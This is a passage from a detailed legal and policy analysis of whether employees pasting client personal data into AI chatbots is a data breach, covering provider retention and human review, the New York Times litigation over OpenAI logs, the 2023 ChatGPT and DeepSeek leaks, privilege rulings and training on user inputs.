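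The missing contract and the missing approval have different effects. If the insurer's management approves a free chatbot, the paste is no longer a breach on the Dutch approach, but the Victorian reasoning about control still applies because the provider is just as free to use the file. If the insurer has bought a business service but the clerk uses a private account, both regulators would object. Buying a business service therefore doesn't solve the problem if staff still use private accounts.

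### Approved business services

Neither regulator treats all use of AI at work as a breach. OVIC says that tools bought at an enterprise level carry different risks, which it covers in separate guidance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises employers to agree with staff on whether they may use chatbots and which data they may enter.

OVIC defines publicly available tools as ones that people can reach through a browser or an app, and gives free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and others as examples. Paid personal subscriptions are harder to classify because they are neither free nor enterprise products, but they usually run on consumer terms, so they belong with the public tools.

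An enterprise contract does not remove every objection either. The Victorian order also barred child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product for organisations. The regulator gave no separate reason in its report, but accuracy is the most plausible one. A contract can limit what Microsoft does with a family's data, but it can't prevent a model from describing an abused doll as a suitable toy. McCannon similarly wrote in the department's reply to OVIC that poorly checked output is a significant risk even with secure and approved tools.

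### Is the provider really an outsider to worry about?

One objection to treating a clerk's use of ChatGPT like the loss of a laptop on a train is that the insurer knows which company has the data, whereas it has no idea who has the laptop. OpenAI must also follow its own privacy terms, and it probably has better security than a doctor's practice.

It does miss something, mostly about the degree of risk, but even a careful recipient needs permission. The privacy terms also help the insurer less than they appear to, because they govern the provider's relationship with the clerk, who chooses the training setting and decides when to delete the chat. If the clerk resigns, as the Victorian worker did, the account presumably goes with them. The provider can revise its terms without asking the insurer, which may not know it has anything at stake.

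The provider's good conduct matters more when the insurer decides whom to tell. Under the EDPB's breach guidelines, some unintended recipients can count as trusted, such as a regular supplier whose procedures the organisation knows. This can reduce the likely harm, but the disclosure is still a breach. An insurer that already has a business contract with the provider could argue with some force that the provider is trusted, and could at least ask it to delete the clerk's chat. An insurer that has never dealt with the provider is relying on terms it didn't agree to and on the provider's word that the file is gone.

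## How long providers keep prompts, and leaks from what they keep

A provider may delete the chat, the attached file, the safety logs and the backups on different schedules, so it can sincerely tell the insurer that the clerk's file is gone while copies of it remain. The schedules matter because a provider can only leak, or hand over to a court, data it still has.

### What deleting a chat removes

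By default, the clerk's conversation stays in the account until the clerk deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. On a business account, the employer's retention policy can also remove it. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase a chat, counted from when someone deletes it.

ChatGPT can save an uploaded document separately from the chat, in an area called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A clerk who uploads a medical report and then deletes the chat may therefore still have the report in the account. On enterprise accounts, OpenAI's backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days. A file uploaded as background knowledge to a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot that a user has set up for a particular task, stays until someone deletes the GPT.

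OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat never appears in the user's history (*Temporary chat in ChatGPT*).

Anthropic keeps some data for much longer. If a consumer lets the company train on their chats, it may keep copies in its training systems for up to five years, after removing identifying details. If the clerk clicks the thumbs-up button under a summary, Anthropic keeps the data connected with that feedback for five years, even for business customers. When its automated systems flag a chat, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A score reveals far less than a claim file, but it may still be information about the clerk.

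If the company misses a detail that points to the client, the five-year copy is still personal data.

The periods below are those that the two companies published for their main services in 2026.

| Service | Default storage | After the customer deletes | What may stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; data needed for security or legal reasons |
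| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Until a user deletes the chat or the employer's policy removes it | Up to 30 days | Data needed for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Depends on the feature | Data needed by law or to prevent harm |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats up to 5 years if training is on; flagged chats 2 years and their scores 7 years; feedback 5 years |
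| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until a user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats 2 years and their scores 7 years; feedback 5 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days from receipt | Stored files go when the customer deletes them | Flagged chats 2 years and their scores 7 years; feedback 5 years |

The last column has no firm upper limit, because both companies reserve the right to keep data for as long as the law requires. The table also omits a difference between OpenAI's business plans. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), administrators controlled retention on ChatGPT Enterprise, but each user controlled it on the smaller Team plan. An insurer on the Team plan would have had to rely on its clerks to delete their own chats.

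### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved API customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers once it has replied. For the insurer's claims software, this would cut storage from 30 days to roughly the time it takes to write the summary.

Most gaps in the arrangement come from features that need storage to work. Several of OpenAI's API functions keep conversations, uploaded files or searchable collections of documents until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI warns that they may do so even when zero data retention is switched on. A developer who adds one of these functions to the claims software could start storing client files without anyone changing the privacy settings. Anthropic also keeps files uploaded for reuse, and it warns that the arrangement may not apply to data that reaches other websites during a web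 search.

Providers also make exceptions for safety. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report such material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content to combat misuse.

A zero data retention agreement also covers fewer products than its name suggests. Anthropic limits it to the API and products that run on the customer's API key, unless the two sides agree otherwise. This excludes Claude for Work, the chat service for organisations. An insurer could truthfully tell a client that it has such an agreement while its clerk's chats stay in the browser history for years.

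In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed the arrangement further. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention and those who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and software can't detect the pattern if the requests aren't stored. Customers who want no storage can keep using older models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

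OpenAI responded in August with a different design. Its automated checks would look for patterns across related requests, but the text would stay on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI would learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

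None of this is a breach. A hospital that turns on 30-day storage to get a better model has authorised the storage. But the person who changes the setting may be a developer, while the hospital's privacy officer still believes that the provider keeps nothing. The hospital would then misinform patients about where their data are. It might also wrongly rely on the American exception for recipients who could not have retained the information.

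### A court order to stop deleting

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want its chat logs as evidence of what ChatGPT reproduces from their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI responded by citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't committed to keeping the deleted data.

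On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). When a user deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It excluded Enterprise, Edu and API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had not stored. Team was a business product, so the order applied to a small insurer with a paid contract just as it did to a clerk with a free account. The insurer could not easily claim that OpenAI had broken its promise to delete data within 30 days, because that promise already had an exception for legal requirements.

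OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers named, most of them news sites. OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. The data presumably goes back to April because chats deleted late that month were still awaiting erasure when the preservation order was issued.

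For four and a half months, the order also required OpenAI to keep deleted chats from Europe, where the GDPR limits how long a company may store personal data. OpenAI's FAQ included the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but OpenAI did not answer yes or no. It wrote that it had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not fit its privacy standards.

### Handing the logs over

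Producing logs in a lawsuit shows them to new people, while preserving them doesn't. The publishers at one point asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in November 2025, and the district judge, Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

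OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. The random sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. It left out business and API customers and predated the chats OpenAI kept under the preservation order. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their consultants were to see it.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as recently discovered, more than two years after the Times sued. If a court case takes that long to establish what a provider holds, an insurer that simply asks the provider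 may not get a complete answer either.

It would be hard to call this a breach, because a court authorised the disclosure and a protective order limits what the recipients may do with the chats. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Judge Stein reasoned that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily and that nobody questioned whether OpenAI had kept the logs legally. That reasoning is fair to the person who typed the prompt, but the insurer's client never gave OpenAI anything, and the judge weighed the privacy of users, not of the people they write about. Removing names protects the client only to the extent that the software recognises identifying details, and the same article cautions that de-identification reduces risk but offers no guarantee.

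A provider can also get into trouble for deleting data promptly. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A privacy regulator could object to OpenAI keeping the same logs.

### Stored data that reached strangers

When a provider's fault shows one customer's data to another, the disclosure is clearly unauthorised. This happened at OpenAI on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that some users could see the titles of another active user's chats, and possibly the first message of a newly created conversation. The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that day. The details included names, e-mail and payment addresses,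 card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers.

The fault was in redis-py, free software that OpenAI used to fetch user information from a fast temporary store. The software reused open connections to the store for successive requests. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before the reply came back, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection, often from another user, could pick up the wrong reply. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data were of the type the second request expected, and ChatGPT showed them as the second user's own. A change OpenAI made to its server at 1 a.m. caused a surge of cancelled requests, which gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data.

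OpenAI believes that very few people's payment details were seen. To see them, a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation e-mail or visit a particular account page during those hours. The 1.2% is therefore the share whose details could have been visible, not the share whose details reached a stranger. This matters for estimating the likely harm, but matters less for deciding whether there was a breach, because the misdirected e-mails and the chat titles had reached people who had no right to them.

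OpenAI was right to take responsibility and apologise, even though the faulty code came from outside volunteers, because it had chosen the software and made the change that set off the leak. Its consumer terms also put it in the position of a controller in European law, with its own duty to report a breach that is likely to put people at risk. OpenAI wrote to the affected users about their payment information, but that doesn't replace a report to a regulator, and OpenAI mentions no such report in its account of the fault.

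The letters also don't reach everyone whose data a chat may contain. If the clerk's chat title had been "Injury claim, Mrs Jansen", a stranger could have read it, and any notice would have gone to the clerk. The insurer would have learned of it only if the clerk had admitted using the private account.

DeepSeek's leak in January 2025 was cruder and potentially much larger. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz, a cloud-security company, found one of the Chinese provider's databases open to the public internet with no password. It contained a significant volume of chat history, internal logs and API secrets, the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Wiz found the database within minutes, and anyone else who found it could have taken full control of it.

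Only DeepSeek's access records could help show whether anyone with worse intentions found the database before Wiz did. The answer is unlikely to change the classification, because Wiz was itself an outsider with no permission to see the chats, and the EDPB treats an honest stranger's access to personal data as a confidentiality breach too. If DeepSeek argued that a database with no password has no security to breach, it would be admitting that it had failed to secure the data.

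DeepSeek was responsible for the open database, but an employer whose staff had pasted client files into the chatbot would still be accountable for letting the data go there. The employer would also need to reassess the risk to its clients, because the open database could have exposed their files to people outside DeepSeek.

### Whether keeping data too long is itself a breach

Neither leak depended on how long the provider had kept the data, but longer storage means a leak can expose more. Privacy laws therefore limit storage separately. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and Victoria's principle 4.2 covers the destruction of data that an organisation no longer needs.

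OVIC applies the Victorian rule to the public body, not the AI company. It reasons that a public tool may keep what staff enter indefinitely, and that the public body may be unable to get the data back and so can't meet its duty to destroy it. In its example of the manager who enters five candidates' CVs, OVIC finds that the company's indefinite storage contravenes principle 4.2, and it treats this as separate from the disclosure itself.

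OVIC's assumption that the text is stored indefinitely is fair for a saved chat that nobody deletes. It is weaker if the manager deletes the chat the same afternoon, because OpenAI and Anthropic would then ordinarily delete the text within about a month, unless one of the exceptions applied. The principle 4.2 problem might then largely disappear, but the candidates' data would still have gone to an outside company without permission.

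None of the regulators or courts discussed so far has called over-long storage a breach by itself, and the definitions mostly suggest that it isn't one. A provider that keeps a file for five years instead of one causes none of the harmful results in the GDPR's definition, because the same company still holds the same file. The best argument for calling it a breach is that the insurer has lost control of the data, which the EDPB sometimes counts as a loss. But the insurer lost control when the clerk pasted the file, and longer storage only prolongs that loss of control.

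The answer is probably the same for a business service that keeps files after the contract required it to delete them. The provider has broken its contract and is using the data for its own purposes without a legal ground. A regulator could fine it for that, but nobody new has seen the data. If an outsider then gets into the archive, that is a breach. The regulator could also penalise the excess storage, because the outsider would have found less if the provider had deleted the files on time.

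## Human review of prompts

Model providers have people read some of what users send, so someone may see a stored prompt even if it never leaks. A clerk who pastes a claim file into a private account accepts this in the provider's terms, but the client described in the file hasn't agreed to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all explain when a person may read a chat. The usual reasons are that software has flagged the chat as harmful, the company is checking the quality of its model's answers, or the user has sent feedback or asked for help.

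### Safety flags and the police

OpenAI scans chats with automated tools, including classifiers and software that compares uploads with known harmful files. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers then assess whatever the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer who opens a chat about an assault claim could therefore go on to read other clients' files in the same account. If the clerk shares a chat, recipients can also report it, and a trained team helps review those reports.

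The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time. An ordinary claim file is unlikely to lead to a police report because it describes something that has already happened. A threatening letter from a claimant might, if the clerk pastes it in and asks for a reply. The police could then receive personal data about someone who has never used ChatGPT.

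OpenAI may have to ban the user who wrote a flagged chat, so it can hardly separate the chat from the user's account. Instead, it limits reviewers' access, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality.

Users of the consumer services can't switch off safety review. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to model improvement. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows human review for protection even in temporary chats. Anthropic blocks its staff from opening consumer chats by default but makes an exception for enforcing its usage policy. It may also use flagged chats for safety research and to improve its internal safety models.

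### Quality checks, feedback and support

Google describes its quality checks in the most detail. Reviewers, some from outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI may also send selected portions of consumer content to outside firms for data annotation, which means labelling text so a model can learn from it.

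Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms for review. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises to separate the data from the user's ID before any review, limit access to a small number of people involved in training, and filter or obscure sensitive data.

Unlinking prompts from the account protects the clerk much more than the client. A reviewer who doesn't know which clerk typed the prompt can still read the client's name, address and injuries in the pasted file. Only the filtering could help the client, if it catches the relevant details.

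Users can opt out of quality checks, but sending feedback can undo that choice. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep activity" setting and later submits feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. A clerk who complains about one bad summary could send Google a whole day's claim files. If a user chooses to share data with feedback, Anthropic treats that as consent for its staff to access the data.

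OpenAI's staff and contractors may also open a consumer user's content when they ask for help, or to troubleshoot product faults, even ones the user never reported.

### What a business contract switches off

A business contract usually ends review for model improvement, but not always review for safety. According to the copy of OpenAI's terms in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, OpenAI may run automated classifiers on any business data and sets separate rules for human review of each service. Authorised employees may access API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised outside contractors may also have access.

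The rules for ChatGPT Enterprise are narrower. *ChatGPT privacy policy*, a summary by the privacy software company Usercentrics, lists three reasons for staff access: resolving incidents, recovering conversations with the customer's explicit permission, and meeting legal requirements. Based on these descriptions, more people might be able to read a file sent through the insurer's claims software than one a clerk pastes into ChatGPT Enterprise.

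Human reviewers may still read prompts when a customer buys the model from a cloud company. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and under its *Abuse monitoring* rules as of March 2025, flagged prompts and answers went to automated and human review by default.

Google promises its Workspace customers that their content is "not human reviewed or otherwise used" for training generative models outside their organisation without permission. This could mean that nobody at Google reads the content, or only that nobody reads it for training. An insurer that cares about the difference should have its contract state which meaning applies.

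Feedback is also a gap, because a Workspace user who rates an answer in Gmail or Docs may send Google the prompt, the answer and the documents used to produce it, unless the user unticks the boxes for sharing them. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months, though it doesn't use it to train the generative models behind Workspace. Google calls feedback voluntary, but the clerk makes that choice, and the insurer's own rules determine whether the clerk may give permission on its behalf.

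Google also offers client-side encryption, which makes it technically impossible for its systems and employees to read the content. Gemini can't read it either, so it can't summarize the content for the clerk.

### What regulators have said about reviewers

OVIC's hiring manager example is the most direct official treatment of human review. The overseas trainers see the candidates' papers and the manager's request for six paragraphs recommending Candidate A, so they learn whom the manager has chosen.

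OVIC finds a disclosure in its parole example, even though nobody at the company reads anything. In its hiring example, it writes that the trainers' review "results in a disclosure", which suggests that nothing was disclosed until somebody read the text. But two of the four contraventions in that example, on transfers out of Victoria and on destroying data, come from how the company stores the text and would remain if no trainer had opened it. OVIC probably included the trainers to show what can happen after a disclosure. The example is guidance, and a court might read the principles differently.

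OIPC, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, also warns that an AI company may use or share people's inputs without their knowledge. OIPC adapted this warning from OVIC's material, so it adds little independent support.

In Europe, Google relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground in the GDPR, when it uses chats to improve its services and protect users. It relies on the same ground to process data about other people in a user's request. If that ground holds, Google's reviewers may lawfully read a claim file that reached Google through the insurer's breach. The insurer can't rely on Google's ground for its own disclosure, and Google tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to use.

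### Does somebody have to have read the file?

On OVIC's reasoning in the child protection case, there would be a disclosure even if nobody at the provider read the prompt, because the department lost control of the data when the worker sent it.

American courts have disagreed over a similar question in wiretap suits. The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids outsiders from reading a communication in transit without consent, but a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it. Judges must decide whether a software vendor that handles a company's calls or chats is an outsider. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains the two tests they use. Under the "extension" test, the vendor is a tool of the company, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, the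 vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversations for its own purposes, even if it never does.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers complained that Google's software had transcribed and analysed their calls to customer service centres, including Verizon's. The federal court in Northern California dismissed the first complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it, and on 10 February 2025 it let the amended version proceed under the capability test. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains that the court thought it wrong to read a requirement of actual use into the whole section. The court also rejected Google's argument that Google had not trained its models on the calls, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

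A consumer chatbot provider would easily meet the capability test, since its terms allow it to use chats for its own purposes. But if technical ability is enough, the test is far too broad, because many cloud companies could read what they store for their customers. OVIC's reasoning is easier to defend because it depends on what the provider is free to do, which a contract can restrict.

Plaintiffs have done worse when they had to produce evidence that someone read their data. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (2025), people typed their family situation and medical history into an online form for a life insurance quote while a software vendor's tool ran on the page. The insurer won because no evidence showed that the vendor had read or tried to read the answers in transit. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a similar result in *Gutierrez v. Converse*,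 which concerned the chat feature on a retailer's website. The evidence there showed at most that the vendor could read the messages, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Courts use the capability test to decide whether the vendor is an outsider, while the courts in *Torres* and *Gutierrez* considered whether the vendor had read anything. The plaintiffs in *Ambriz* only had to make a plausible allegation, and the court accepted their claim that Google's software had learned the contents of the calls as they happened. If software can "read" in this sense, a chatbot reads every prompt, and whether humans also review prompts hardly matters.

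The law is unsettled even within California. In October 2025 another federal judge ruled in a suit over tracking software on an eating disorder clinic's website. The judge found that the tracking company had not read the patient's communications in transit, and remarked that courts were "all over the map" on what "in transit" means online, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025). Capability claims may also fail for lack of actual harm. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, points to *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that routine website tracking caused no such harm. A person who can show only that a company might have used their data may therefore be unable to sue in federal court, though this limit wouldn't stop a privacy regulator.

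The wiretap cases are only a loose guide to breach law. Reviewers generally read stored chats, so a rule about reading messages in transit would mostly not cover them. Breach laws also use different tests. HIPAA comes closest to requiring that someone read the data, because one factor in its risk assessment is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. The GDPR lists unauthorised disclosure and unauthorised access separately, which suggests that a disclosure can occur even if no one reads the data.

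The better view is that sending data to a provider is a disclosure if the provider has a right to read it, and that actual reading affects how serious the disclosure is. A client whose file was deleted unread is harmed much less than one whose medical history a contractor studied and labelled, but an insurer usually can't tell which happened.

### Confidentiality and legal privilege

In February 2026, judges in New York and London published views on whether people who type into a chatbot can expect confidentiality. Both were considering legal privilege, which lets a client withhold communications with a lawyer from an opponent.

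Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on possible defence strategies. He did this without his lawyers' direction and later gave them the results. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the government could inspect the documents.

Rakoff, the trial judge, reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the chats were not confidential and that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff found the last point a closer question, but held that it depended on whether Heppner sought advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any, and not on whether he later shared the results with his lawyers. In Rakoff's view, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if the lawyers had told Heppner to use it. On confidentiality,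 the judge relied largely on Anthropic's privacy policy, under which the company collected prompts and answers, trained on them and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff treated the company's right to do these things as enough, without asking whether anyone there had read the chats. This is close to OVIC's reasoning about control.

Critics say Rakoff gave the policy too much weight. Lawfare published a comparison with cloud storage, where a law firm can store privileged documents without losing protection if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The comparison works well for a business service but less well for a consumer account whose terms allow training and human review.

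A Michigan federal court reached a more protective result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff had no lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court held that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary. The case concerned work product, the American protection for material that a side prepares for litigation. Sharing such material with an outsider who is not an adversary does not necessarily end the protection, so the court could protect the plaintiff without finding the chats confidential. The phrase "tools, not persons" also leaves out the company behind a consumer chatbot and the company's reviewers.

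The British case is more like the clerk's. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser and solicitor, appeared before the Upper Tribunal because of a fake case citation in an appeal. Under questioning, he said he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded letters from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to have them summarized. He now regarded this as a data breach and promised to tell the clients and his regulators.

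In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal described uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT as placing them "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. According to the headnote, which summarises the legal points, such uploads warrant referral to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but in the judgment itself the tribunal only advised lawyers to consult the ICO.

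The description is factually wrong. ChatGPT is not open source, meaning software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and OpenAI does not publish users' prompts on the internet. The "public domain" reasoning wrongly implies that a stranger could look the letters up. A court could still find a breach of confidentiality, because the documents went to a company the clients had not agreed to. The judges named Microsoft Copilot as a safe "closed source" alternative without saying which version or contract they meant. British Columbia's commissioner, by contrast, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot alongside ChatGPT in its warning about sharing personal data.

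The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the decision as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools. The tribunal was dealing with the lawyers' conduct and didn't have to decide whether any document had lost its privilege, so later courts may give the comment limited weight.

Pasting text into a model can raise questions of both privilege and breach, but the two are separate. Privilege is the right to withhold evidence, and American courts interpret it narrowly because it keeps relevant facts from them. A breach occurs when personal data goes somewhere without authority, and it can oblige an organisation to notify people. Heppner could lose privilege by sharing his own defence plans, although no organisation had lost control of anyone's data. The clerk can cause a breach by pasting in a claim file that no lawyer has seen.

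If the file also contains a solicitor's advice to the insurer, the insurer faces questions about both legal privilege and breach reporting. It might lose the right to withhold the advice in court but decide that the risk to the client is too low to report, or it might keep that right and still have to report a breach of the client's medical details. A finding that the chat was not confidential doesn't settle whether a reviewer saw it or how much harm the client is likely to suffer.

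## Training on user inputs

Some of the chats that reviewers read and label become training data. The claim file then helps shape a later model, which the provider offers to everyone, including people with no connection to the insurer. Many clients would readily call that a breach, but the regulators who have dealt with training have mostly not classified it as one.

### From chat to model

The provider first selects the chats it may use, mostly by type of account and the user's settings. Outsiders rarely see what happens next, but OpenAI had to explain its methods to Italy's privacy regulator, Garante Privacy, whose *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out much of that explanation. It covers the models behind ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI may have changed the details since.

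A model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI told the regulator that more than 99% of this text came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The company adds users' chats later, during fine-tuning, when it trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make its answers more useful and less harmful.

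OpenAI said that before using chats, it separated each one from the user's account, ran a filter to remove personal identifiers the user might have typed, and had people check that prompts with identifiable or sensitive information stayed out of the labelled data. It said it also told the outside contractors who sorted the data to leave out anything personal. The regulator treated OpenAI's efforts to limit personal data in training as a mitigating factor when setting the fine.

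These steps make it much less likely that the client's name or policy number reaches the model. But a filter detects text that resembles an identifier, so it can easily miss a sentence about a crash on a particular street in a particular week. A human reviewer has to read a prompt to confirm that it contains no medical details, so a check meant to protect the client also shows the file to another stranger.

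A company can train a model on a chat directly or through ratings. In direct fine-tuning, the company gives the model a prompt with a good reply and adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. For the clerk's chat, the good reply would be a summary of the client's claim. With ratings, people score or compare answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. OpenAI described this method, reinforcement learning with human feedback, as a way to make harmful or inaccurate answers less likely. Training on ratings exposes the model to much less of the file, because a rating reduces a whole answer to a score, but the raters still have to read the answer.

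The company then tests the new model and releases it, perhaps months after the clerk pasted the file. Until the release, nobody outside the company can get anything from the file through training. Deleting the chat before then may also keep the file out of the model, unless the company has already separated the chat from the clerk's account. The clerk can't see whether that has happened.

### Why the data can't simply be withdrawn

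Fine-tuning changes the model's weights a little at a time. For each small batch of examples, software measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and works out how each weight should move to reduce the error. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, a list of how quickly the error would grow as each weight increased, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A single batch can shift many of a large model's billions of weights. The next batch starts from the shifted weights, so its correction depends on the one before. So even if the company had kept a record of the clerk's batch, subtracting its correction a month later would not produce the model that would have existed without that batch.

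OpenAI told the Italian regulator that its model is not a database but strings of numbers, and that data counts as "dematerialised" once the company has converted it into tokens for training. The second claim is weak, because software can turn tokens back into the original text. How much of the text remains in the model's weights is a separate, harder question. When people ask OpenAI to erase their data, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and filters it from the training data for future models. Neither measure removes anything from a model already in use.

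The company could go back to a copy of the model saved before the clerk's chat was added and repeat the fine-tuning without it. Chats are added after pre-training, so the company would not have to repeat that far more expensive stage. But it would first have to find the chat. It has cut the link to the clerk's account, and its filter may have removed the client's name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, if a controller can't identify someone in its data, most individual rights, including erasure, don't apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

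An insurer negotiating a business contract should care more about a promise not to train on its data than about a promise to delete it. The provider can delete a stored file when the contract ends, but it can't as easily undo the file's effect on a model trained on it.

### Who can opt out

OpenAI says that ChatGPT users could opt out of having their data used for training from the service's launch on 30 November 2022, but at first they had to write to customer support. It added an online form in February 2023. People who didn't use ChatGPT had no way to object until the Italian regulator intervened.

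On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from handling the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met several conditions. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training and rely on either consent or legitimate interests. If it chose legitimate interests, it had to give users an easy way to object. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, under which a company may train on people's data unless they object, whereas consent would have required it to ask them first.

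Whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on user inputs depends on the type of account. Consumers can turn training off, while the companies generally don't train on business customers' content unless those customers agree.

A clerk who uses a private account makes this choice for a client who doesn't know about it. OpenAI warns users not to enter sensitive information, but the company doesn't gain a legal ground for using that information when the clerk ignores the warning.

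The Italian conditions also required OpenAI to offer non-users a tool for objecting to training on data it had obtained from third parties. The regulator was mainly concerned with text from the web and probably didn't have the client's situation in mind, but the condition covers a client whose details came from an insurance clerk. The tool is of little use to a client who never learns about the paste, which is one practical reason to tell clients even when the risk seems modest.

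### Italy's case against OpenAI

The regulator opened its inquiry after news of the March 2023 fault in ChatGPT, and soon extended it to training. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023.

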